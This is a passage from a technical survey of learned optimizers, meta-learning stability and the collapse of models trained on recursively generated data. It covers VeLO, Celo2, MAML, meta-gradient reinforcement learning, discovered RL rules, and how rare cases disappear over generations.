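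The result was a good general-purpose optimizer, though not the best available. Without tuning, it averaged a normalised loss of 0.113 on 100 held-out tasks (lower is better). Adam averaged 0.152 when the researchers tuned its learning rate separately for each task over 14 tries. A stronger hand-designed optimizer averaged 0.086 when they tried ten preset configurations on each task and kept the best.

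Metz and colleagues then used this optimizer in place of Adam to train new optimizers from random weights. For 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast as optimizers trained by Adam with a tuned learning rate. None of the 6,000 training tasks had resembled training an optimizer, so the learned optimizer had generalised well beyond them.

After 10,000 outer steps, however, performance got worse and training diverged. The optimizer had been trained only on runs of up to 10,000 steps, and Metz and colleagues suggest that it needed longer ones. It also made no progress until they clipped every gradient value to between −0.1 and 0.1. Adam had needed the same clipping, but they had expected the learned optimizer's built-in adjustable clipping to be enough.

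The experiment covered a single generation. Adam trained the first learned optimizer, which then trained its successors, but the successors did not train any others. The experiment showed that a learned optimizer could train other optimizers for a while, but not that the results would improve from one generation to the next.

### Ten optimizers that trained one another

The 2021 experiment closed the loop. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, ten optimizers with random weights trained one another for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 CPU cores, with no hand-designed optimizer anywhere in the process. It worked as follows:

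1. Each optimizer receives its outer updates from a randomly chosen member of the population.
2. About every three hours, two randomly chosen optimizers compete on 100 tasks. The winner's weights survive, and so does its pairing with the optimizer that was training it.
3. There is then a 50% chance of switching to a different trainer, and a 10% chance of drawing a new segment length of 200, 300, 400 or 800 steps.

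Early on, the optimizers diverged or learned very slowly, as one would expect when the optimizers training them were also random. After several days, some performed about as well as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks, and progress sped up. By the end, the population outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned Adam's learning rate separately for each task.

The external signal was strong throughout. Selection used results on 100 real tasks, and the outer gradients came from losses on tasks of the same kind. People had written these tasks, and no optimizer could change them or their scoring. The winner's trainer was copied along with the winner, so selection also favoured optimizers that were good at training others. A better member could replace one that diverged, much as fitness monotonic execution seldom reruns a bad self-modification.

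The paper describes one population and no version without selection, so it's unclear how much of the stability came from selection and how much from the task losses. The final comparison also uses the training tasks, so it shows that the loop could optimize those tasks but is little evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar problems.

### VeLO and the limits of scale

If learned optimizers fail on unfamiliar problems, one response is to train them on far more problems. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO*, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, estimate that this was roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

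VeLO has two levels. For each group of weights in the model, a recurrent network takes summary statistics as input and produces the settings of a tiny network, which then updates the individual weights. The outer loop again used evolution strategies, but it ran each task to completion and optimized only for the final training loss. This avoided the bias of short segments but required a great deal of compute.

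VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks in a benchmark. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. But Metz and colleagues report that it was unreliable beyond 200,000 steps and sometimes diverged on tasks far from its training distribution. They released a version with "guard rails" that keeps the number of optimizer steps below 150,000 by combining several batches of data into each step.

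*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), an independent re-evaluation, found weaker results for VeLO. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on four larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group. The hand-designed optimizers used default settings, which should have favoured VeLO, but VeLO had the lowest training loss after a fixed number of steps on only one of the four workloads.

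VeLO was also not free of tuning, although its developers had claimed it was. The user must enter the number of training steps in advance, and VeLO sets its step sizes accordingly. When Rezk and colleagues entered 75% of the real number, VeLO reached a training target it had otherwise missed on an advertising dataset, but no longer reached the target on a graph dataset.

The speed results were mixed. The benchmark gives a score of 1 to an optimizer that is always the fastest to reach the target. For reaching training targets within a fixed time, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For validation targets, which use data outside the training set, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best hand-designed optimizer 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suggest that fitting the training data less closely helped VeLO on validation, because several of the workloads were prone to overfitting. Four workloads are too few for a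 general verdict, but they show that the large speedups on VeLO's own benchmark didn't carry over reliably.

### Did the speed-up continue?

There is no sign that the acceleration of 2021 continued after the ten-day run. In 2022, Metz and colleagues wrote that the optimizers from the two self-training experiments were too unreliable to be the only ones used for outer training. They then tested whether VeLO could do better.

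In the most direct test, VeLO trained a new copy of its own architecture on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, and the new optimizer soon matched Adam with a tuned learning rate on more than half of the evaluation tasks. But training diverged after about 500 steps, even though VeLO's own training had included some tasks in which the model being trained was another learned optimizer.

Two further tests suggest that noise in the outer gradient and an unfamiliar architecture both contributed to the failure. On a small set of image tasks, VeLO also diverged when it trained its own architecture with small batches. Batches four times as large, which average out more of the noise, made training much more stable, though VeLO still did worse than well-tuned Adam. At full scale, VeLO could train the older and simpler architecture from 2020, which kept improving over three days. Metz and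 colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

Even if this kind of loop worked reliably, improvement would eventually plateau. A better trainer finds good weights for the next optimizer sooner, but the best weights it could find depend on the architecture and the tasks, which the loop doesn't change.

### Smaller optimizers with more hand-written parts

Work since VeLO has made learned optimizers more stable and reduced the compute needed to train them, partly by having them control less of the training process. Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. A small network still computes the update, but the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule. Celo2 also divides each update by its own typical size, so the learned part can't make the steps larger and larger, though an update can still point the wrong way.

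Moudgil and colleagues tested the normalisation on a simplified version of Celo2, which trained a language model with 30 million weights. Validation loss was 3.96 with raw updates and 3.81 with normalised ones. Adding the normalisation only after outer training gave 3.99, so the optimizer benefited only when it was trained with normalisation. Task variety mattered even more. Randomly rescaling the models' weights during outer training makes a few tasks behave like many, and without it the loss was 4.42.

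The full Celo2 borrows more from hand-designed optimizers. It reshapes its updates to weight matrices so that a few directions don't dominate, a technique from Muon. For biases and other one-dimensional weights, it uses AdamW, a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. This combination stayed stable when training a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its own training, and outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, a variant of Celo2 practically tied with Muon, with a loss of 3.3559 to Muon's 3.3564.

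Celo2's training used unrolls of at most 2,000 steps, but real training runs are much longer. Huang and colleagues introduced ELO, which trains optimizers on later steps without repeating the early ones each time. It saves the state of the model at the lowest loss during an unroll, just before the loss levels off or diverges. In the final setup, 80% of new unrolls start from a saved state. When Huang and colleagues raised this share from 10% to 90%, the latest step included in the optimizer's training rose from about 5,000 to 91,000.

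On its own, this made outer training unstable. The optimizer reached the difficult late stages before it had learned to take reliable steps, its errors accumulated, and the outer gradients became large and noisy. Huang and colleagues fixed this by having an ordinary optimizer supervise the early phase. At first, the model follows only the ordinary optimizer's steps, and the outer loss measures how closely the learned optimizer's proposals match them in direction and size. Control then passes gradually to the learned optimizer, until it takes every step and the outer loss depends only on the task.

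They applied ELO to Celo2 and to a simpler optimizer that handles each weight separately. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for two standard image models, trained for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

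The simple optimizer gained the most, probably because it had no normalisation to protect it on long runs. In language modelling, Celo2 with ELO beat tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on GPT-2 models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, it still improved on plain Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They trained the optimizers on only four tiny image tasks, in under seven GPU-hours, so larger-scale training might narrow the gap. ELO still relies on hand-designed optimizers, so it is not a self-training loop. AdamW performs the outer updates, and the supervisor in the early phase is AdamW for the simple optimizer and Muon for Celo2.

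## How stable is meta-learning beyond optimizers?

Learned optimizers are one branch of meta-learning, in which an outer loop improves some part of how a system learns. Other branches learn a network's starting weights, its training objective, or an entire reinforcement learning rule. Many of them share the main difficulty of learned optimizers, because the outer gradient must still pass through the inner loop. Even without numerical problems, they can fail by doing well on the training tasks but not learning to adapt to new ones.

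### Learning where to start

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the method of *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), keeps ordinary gradient descent as the learning rule and learns only the weights it starts from. For each training task, the inner loop takes N steps on a few examples:

θ(i) = θ(i−1) − α ∇L(θ(i−1))

The outer loop measures the loss of the final weights θ(N) on other examples from the same task, and adjusts θ(0) to lower the total over many tasks. For one task, the outer gradient is

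[I − αH(0)] … [I − αH(N−1)] g(N)

where H(i) is the curvature of the loss at step i, and g(N) is the gradient on the other examples after the last step. Learned optimizers have the same kind of product in their outer gradients, over hundreds or thousands of steps. MAML often takes only five, but even that can cause trouble. Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018), in *How to train your MAML*, show three runs from different random starts, two of which became erratic. They partly blame the network, which had four layers and no shortcuts between them, so the gradient had to pass through the same layers again and again.

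Their main remedy was to sum the held-out losses from every inner step instead of using only the last one, which gives the gradient shorter paths back to the starting weights. All steps count equally at first, and the last step counts for more as training proceeds. They also ignored second derivatives for the first 50 of 150 epochs and saw no exploding or vanishing gradients in those runs. With all their changes combined, all three runs converged.

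| Version of MAML (Omniglot, 20 classes, one example each) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original method, as replicated | 91.27 |
| With loss after every step | 91.53 |
| With second derivatives only after epoch 50 | 92.30 |
| With separate normalisation for each inner step | 95.35 |
| With learned step sizes per layer and step | 95.77 |
| All changes | 97.65 |

The change that most improved stability barely affected accuracy. This may be partly because each test score came from an ensemble of the three epochs that did best on validation data, so a run that later became erratic could still score well.

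Ignoring second derivatives throughout would take less computation, but it changes where training ends up. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) proves that full MAML can bring its outer gradient as close to zero as desired, while the first-order version can't. Suppose two tasks have the losses θ²/2 and 3(θ − 1)²/2, and the inner loop takes one step with α = 0.25. That step covers a quarter of the distance to the minimum in the first task and three quarters in the second. The best starting point is 0.25, which is closer to the first task's minimum because that task adapts more slowly. The first-order version settles at 0.5, where the total loss after adaptation is a third higher than at 0.25.

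The method was also unstable when researchers applied it to language models. *MAML-en-LLM* (2024) reports spiky losses and extreme sensitivity to the learning rate, and recommends early stopping and gradient clipping.

### Solving the tasks without learning to adapt

A run can also converge smoothly to the wrong solution. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, trained networks to estimate how far an object in a picture had turned from its reference pose. Each object was a separate task, and the network could work out the reference pose from a few labelled pictures. But with only 50 training objects, a network could instead store every reference pose in its weights and ignore the labelled pictures. It would then do well on new pictures of those objects and badly on any other object.

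Yin and colleagues call this memorisation. It is complete when

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where ŷ is the prediction, D the task's labelled examples, x the new input and θ the learned weights. I stands for mutual information, which is zero here when the examples make no difference to the prediction. Training loss gives no warning, because the networks that memorised had lower training error than those that learned to adapt. A more useful check is accuracy on the training tasks before any adaptation, which should be near chance.

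In image classification, the usual fix is to shuffle the labels, so that a character is class 3 in one task and class 11 in the next. No fixed function can then solve every task. When Yin and colleagues instead gave each Omniglot character a permanent label, MAML scored 7.8% on new characters with 20 classes and one example per class, compared with 5% for guessing.

Shuffling doesn't work where labels have a fixed meaning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests drugs from a patient's symptoms and medical history, where nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random. For such cases they penalise the amount of information in the weights that the inner loop leaves unchanged. Storing the answers to every training task takes more information than learning to use the examples, so the penalty favours adaptation. It raised accuracy on the Omniglot test to 83.3% and cut MAML's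 squared error on poses from 5.39 to 2.26.

The gain was smaller in absolute terms on Mini-ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 43.6%. Choosing the class of the most similar example gave 41.1%. Weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that shrinks all weights alike, reduced error much less than the new penalty. For another meta-learner on the pose task, the error was 8.48 with neither, 6.86 with weight decay and 2.89 with the new penalty.

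### Tuning the objective during training

MAML learns from many tasks before it meets a new one. Meta-gradient reinforcement learning can run both loops at once on a single task. A reinforcement learning agent usually tries to maximise a return, a sum of future rewards in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ. A low discount often speeds up early learning but makes the agent short-sighted. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent tune γ and a second setting, λ, which controls how much the return relies on the agent's own predictions:

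1. Update the agent on one stretch of experience with the current γ and λ.
2. Evaluate the updated agent on another stretch, using fixed reference values for both settings.
3. Calculate how γ and λ affected the update, and adjust them to improve the evaluation.

The fixed reference discount matters because raising γ can increase the return without changing the agent's behaviour. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles its return from 100 to 200. If the evaluation used the adjustable discount, the outer loop could improve its score just by raising γ.

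On 57 Atari video games, the self-tuning agent had a median score of 292.9%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. The same agent with a hand-tuned fixed discount scored 211.9%. These games began from positions in human play. Under another standard starting procedure, the lead was smaller, 287.6% to 257.1%.

Tuning the objective also makes the agent's predictions inaccurate whenever the discount, γ, changes, because the agent learned to predict returns under the old one. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the current settings to the agent's network as an input. A version that tuned only γ scored 267.9% with this input. Without it, the score fell to 183%, which is worse than with no tuning at all.

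Later work let learning systems learn more of their own objective. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a neural network replaces the formula for the agent's training target and learns while the agent does.

### A target from the learner's own future

An outer loop that looks only a few steps ahead tends to favour short-term gains, as short unrolls do with learned optimizers. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, address this by using the learner's own later state as a target:

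1. Apply the learned update rule for K steps.
2. Continue for another L − 1 steps with the same rule, then take one gradient step on the true objective. The result is the target.
3. Adjust the rule so that its first K steps end closer to the target.

Without the gradient step on the true objective, the learned updates can grow without bound. Suppose a rule moves a single weight by w at every step, with K = 1 and a target four steps further ahead. The target is always 4w away, so matching it means increasing w, whatever the objective is. If each outer update increases w by a tenth of that gap, w grows by 40% per update and is about 29 times as large after ten updates.

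Flennerhag and colleagues observed a feedback loop of this kind in a small grid world. One object gave a reward of +1 and another −1, and the rewards swapped every 100,000 steps. The outer loop learned how large a bonus to give the agent for acting randomly, which helps it explore after a swap. When every update towards the target used the learned rule, the bonus rose to its maximum and performance collapsed. A final update without the bonus prevented this, because it moved the target towards actions that had earned real reward.

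The outer loop also treats the target as fixed, so it can't close the gap by moving the target towards the learner. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the outer loop controlled only a few settings of a hand-designed agent, so the agent learned from real rewards even during the self-generated steps. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that, without noise, an outer update improves the true objective when the target lies in a suitable direction and the steps are small enough. A more distant target carries more information but is more likely to lie in the wrong direction.

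On Atari, the method reached a median score of about 610%, compared with about 350% for STACX, the self-tuning agent it was built on. With L = 1, where the target is a single ordinary step away, the score was already about 500%. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 30% of the total improvement to looking further ahead, and the rest to how they scaled the target step and measured distance from the target. *Meta-Learning with Self-Improving Momentum Target* (2022) instead uses a slow-moving average of the learner as the target, and reports better few-shot results than with the bootstrapped target.

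### A discovered learning rule

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their article in *Nature*, describes a much larger experiment in which the outer loop learned the loss function itself. A neural network, the meta-network, defines the loss from an agent's rewards and predictions. Some predictions have no preset meaning, so the outer loop can discover what is worth predicting. Some of these came to reflect upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future behaviour would be.

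The meta-network began with random weights. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusted the shared meta-network to improve their performance. Oh and colleagues then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents. One version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Another, Disco103, also learned from the game collections ProcGen and DMLab-30. Its training used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*.

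Disco57 transferred to ProcGen and DMLab-30 without training on them. Oh and colleagues also tested both versions on three other unseen games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules performed well on unseen environments and matched or beat leading algorithms on several benchmarks. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of training environments, and with the total amount of experience. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used to discover them.

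Game rewards guided both the agents and the meta-network, so the loop had a strong external signal. It was also less self-referential than the 2021 population of learned optimizers, because the discovered rule did not train the meta-network that contained it.

### Transfer tests in 2026

Gaspard used the same discovery method, with far less compute, on sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table compares the resulting rule, GREMLIN, with Disco103 and the hand-designed algorithm DQN on six human-designed games. Each score is an average over five agents, and higher is better.

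| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two games. On Breakout it was hardly better than the untrained rule, even though Breakout was one of the 57 Atari games it had learned from. But Gaspard's agents were small, saw the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for only 4 million steps, so this is more a harsh test of transfer to new conditions than a fair ranking of the algorithms.

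Some of Disco103's apparent strengths depend on how it is compared with other algorithms. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) reversed an agent's controls partway through Catch, a simple game. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, scoring 0.516 higher on average after the switch. When Luo matched how much past experience the two algorithms stored, DQN led by 0.090.

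Luo also studied the memory that Disco103 builds up while training an agent. With this memory, it could learn Catch at reward scales from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal size, but it failed at the smaller scales when Luo kept resetting the memory to zero. When Luo transferred memory from a run with rewards a million times larger, the new agent scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if it was held fixed. Memory from a run at the same scale gave about 0.9 either way. Inherited memory therefore did the most harm when it was unsuitable and the system couldn't revise it.

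Disco103 learned its rule from agents working alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning. In a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066. But when they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained partner, the score was 0.119 lower than before training. The team's gain was therefore weak evidence that the agent itself had improved. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard hand-designed method, including with unfamiliar partners, so the short experiment had underestimated it.

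### How much does task variety help?

Only the right kind of variety helps prevent memorisation. Shuffling labels works, even though it adds no new images, because the same image then needs different answers in different tasks, which forces the system to use the examples.

There is less reason to think that variety prevents exploding gradients. Antoniou and colleagues kept generating new training tasks without repeating earlier ones, but two of the three MAML runs in their stability comparison still became erratic. Changing the outer loss and its gradients helped.

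The evidence on discovered rules is mostly about transfer. Disco103's additional environments were both harder and more varied than Atari, so comparing it with Disco57 can't isolate the effect of variety. After training on sixteen games, GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on those games and on ten others. On four unseen games from the same generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Its gains on human-designed games were less reliable. On Space Invaders, three of five agents came close to DQN's average, but the other two did worse than agents using the untrained rule.

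Training on several dozen tasks may not be enough for an agent to generalise to new tasks if they differ enough from the training tasks. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matched standard meta-reinforcement learning on 45 robot-control tasks but failed to generalise to five held-out ones.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a "severe lack of comparison" between meta-learning methods in this area. Gaspard's result comes from a single discovery run, which can't show how often discovery fails. Gaspard proposes comparing a fixed set of games with a steady supply of new ones, using equal training compute. Repeating both versions many times would show whether variety makes the outer loop more stable or only helps the surviving rules transfer.

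## Why do models trained on generated data lose rare cases first?

Generated data can carry errors from one model to the next even when the new model starts from scratch. In the simplest data loop, known as *replace*, each generation trains only on what the previous one generated. A rare case then survives only if it appears in every generation's sample, as common cases almost always do.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. The model first loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases lie. Later, its output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

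### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues argue that the main source of error is finite sampling. A model learns only from the examples it receives, and any finite set can leave something out. This error disappears as the sample grows.

Models that are too simple for the data add errors of their own. If the data has two separate peaks and the model can represent only one, it puts a lot of probability between them, where there is hardly any data. With unlimited samples and perfect training, this error would happen only once, because the next model could fit the first model's single peak exactly.

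Training also introduces errors, because gradient descent favours some solutions over others and the loss may not measure exactly what the developers want. These errors remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it.

Finite samples, limited models and imperfect training can offset or amplify one another's errors. A more flexible model can fit the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit more of the noise in a small sample. Finite samples are the clearest reason why rare cases are lost first. Limited models and imperfect training can also add false cases by giving probability to things that never occurred in the original data.

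### How a rare event disappears

Take a word that makes up one in a thousand words of a text. The probability that a sample of 1,000 words doesn't contain it is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

A model that copies the observed frequencies then assigns the word zero probability and never generates it, so the word is also absent from every later model's training data. A word ten times as common has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being missed.

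Resampling leaves a rare word's count unchanged on average. In the example, the word is missing 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time and appears more than once 26% of the time, which averages to one appearance. The process is one-sided only because a word that goes missing can't come back.

The loss of rare cases is easy to overlook because their combined share of the data can stay the same while most of them disappear. Suppose 1,000 rare words each have a probability of 0.0001, so that together they make up 10% of the text. A sample of 1,000 words will still consist of 10% rare words on average, but it will contain only about 95 of the 1,000 distinct rare words.

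If the loop runs for long enough, a single word remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last one equals its original probability. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long words last, and found that the time grows roughly in proportion to how often a word occurred in the original data. For a large body of text, their formula gives approximately these chances that a word has disappeared:

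| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

Suresh and colleagues also tested their bounds on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The bounds held with a million generated tokens per generation. Neural language models, by contrast, normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle return, but common sampling methods set the smallest probabilities to zero.

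### Why a bell curve narrows

Something similar happens to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose each generation fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to n numbers drawn from the previous generation's curve, which has mean μ and variance σ². The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the observed numbers as probable as possible, uses the sample mean x̄ and the variance

s² = (1/n) Σ (x(i) − x̄)²

This underestimates the true variance, because x̄ comes from the same numbers and so lies closer to them than μ does. Rewriting the formula in terms of μ shows by how much:

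s² = (1/n) Σ (x(i) − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right is σ² on average. The second is σ²/n on average, because that is the variance of a mean of n numbers. The expected variance of the next generation is therefore

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the expected variance, and 0.99^100, or about 37%, is left after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that removing this kind of bias slows the loss of variety, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

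Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and factors that average 1 can still have a product below 1. For example, 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75. With n = 100, a typical run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the unbiased estimate, and about 13% with the maximum-likelihood estimate. A few runs with unusually large variance keep the average higher.

The mean also drifts by about σ/√n in each generation, with nothing to pull it back, until the variance is too small to move it much further.

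All of this happens slowly when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation, so with a million samples, collapse would take on the order of a million generations. Increasing the sample size each generation can prevent collapse altogether. *Context Collapse* proves that the variance collapses unless the data grows fast enough or the loop retains old data. For instance, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance never falls, on average, more than about 2% below the original variance.

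The first experiments on model collapse found damage within ten generations. Something besides finite samples must have been speeding it up, because collapse caused by finite samples alone would hardly matter in practice.

### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues released their work as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature* published it the following year. They used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles. The loop worked as follows:

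1. Split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. Give the current model each block and have it write the next 64 tokens, which produces a generated dataset as large as the original.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the generated dataset, and repeat.

Over five runs with no real text after the first generation, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. Performance clearly declined, but OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had still learned much of the task. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

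The generated samples look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a confused but relevant paragraph about architecture. The generation 5 model produced a long list of languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to try to rule it out as the cause, but perplexity doubled compared with the original.

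Later generations produced more text that the original model considered highly probable, but also some that it would almost never have written. Rare cases from the real data were becoming rarer while unusual errors became more common, so a simple measure of how unusual the output is could miss the problem.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran the loop with image generators, training them from scratch in each generation. (MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease.) They trained StyleGAN2 on faces and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, on handwritten digits. They measured how realistic the generated images were (precision) and how much of the variety of real images the generated ones covered (recall).

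When sampling was unbiased, precision and recall both fell. A cross-hatched pattern in the faces became stronger with each generation, and by generation 10 the digits were illegible.

People usually bias image generators towards typical outputs, because these tend to look better. Alemohammad and colleagues measure this bias with a number λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means only the most typical outputs. With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose, but recall fell faster than with unbiased sampling. In a run with λ at 0.8, the digits still looked realistic at generation 10, but the model produced little more than a single version of each.

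Sampling bias helps explain why collapse can be so fast. In the Gaussian case, it multiplies the variance by λ each generation. If λ is 0.8, about a tenth of the variance remains after ten generations, regardless of sample size.

In the OPT-125m experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which follows five candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This strongly favours typical text, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from finite samples.

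### From new images to copies

Variance may also be the wrong thing to measure. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance takes an extremely large number of generations to become negligible, whereas the quality and variety of images deteriorate quickly. They describe collapse in diffusion models as a shift from generalisation to memorisation, in which early models produce new images and later ones copy images from their training set.

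Researchers trained a series of image models from scratch, the first on between 1,024 and 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and each later one on images generated by the model before it. They measured copying by the average distance from each generated image to the most similar training image. This distance fell almost exponentially over the generations. It fell more slowly with more images, and with only 1,024 the model was already memorising in the first generation.

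The training set stayed the same size within each run, so a shortage of images can't explain the change. But the entropy of the training data fell. The generated images gathered in many tight clusters, although the clusters together still covered roughly the same range as before. Variance mostly measures that overall range, so it can stay high while the images within each cluster become nearly identical.

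Entropy correlated with the logarithm of the copying measure at 0.91, and variance correlated much more weakly. But part of the correlation with entropy may come from how Shi and colleagues measured entropy. They estimated it from the distance between each training image and its nearest neighbour, and the copying measure also uses distances to the nearest training image. The copying is clear from the images, but the correlation alone can't establish that low entropy causes it.

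### What lost tails do to scaling laws

Losing the tails also limits what more data can achieve. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, derived the effect of generated data in a simple model, in which the item of rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β) and the learner gets an item right once it has seen it. With T real examples, the error is roughly

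E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β)

For β = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3. Ignoring constant factors, a million examples give an error of 0.01, and eight million give 0.005.

Now suppose the examples come from a generator that never produces items beyond rank k. However many examples the learner gets, it never sees those items, and the error becomes

E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

With a cut-off at rank 10,000, the new error term is 0.01 and doesn't shrink as the number of generated examples, T, grows. So beyond about a million examples, more generated data hardly helps.

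Such a cut-off arises even if nobody intends it, because a generator trained on a million real examples will have seen few items beyond rank 10,000. Developers also cut tails on purpose with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. Lowering the temperature, another common setting, makes probable tokens even more probable.

Each further generation adds the same amount of error, as in the one-line error model with a = 1. After five further generations of a million examples each, the error is 0.06 instead of 0.01. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 216 times as many examples in every generation.

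Dohmatob and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight language model from Meta, on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages, and then on generated versions of them. The first generated dataset was still useful, but its benefits levelled off as they used more of it. The second was much less useful.

They also trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. This is a convenient test because large divisors are rare. The chance that two random numbers have k as their greatest common divisor is proportional to 1/k². A network trained on real examples learned new divisors in bursts as it received more data, but one trained on generated examples failed to learn some of them. In a task like this, a model that loses rare cases loses a whole skill, even if its average error hardly changes.

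### What disappears from language

The theory predicts that rare cases disappear first, but it doesn't identify which parts of a language those are. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of self-training with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each generation from the same base model on 50,000 generated passages, so damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

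The predictions came from research on iterated learning, in which each person learns an artificial language from the previous person's output. The language becomes more regular as it passes from person to person, because regular patterns are easier to learn. If nobody has to use the language to communicate, it eventually becomes too simple to express much.

| Measure (Guo and colleagues) | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
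|---|---|---|---|
| Regular word forms, English | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Regular word forms, German | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Regular word forms, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Compositional structure, English | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy on new word combinations, English | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Rare irregular verbs changed first. By generation 3, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", while "went" was still largely intact at generation 10. Among 50 English sentence patterns, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures.

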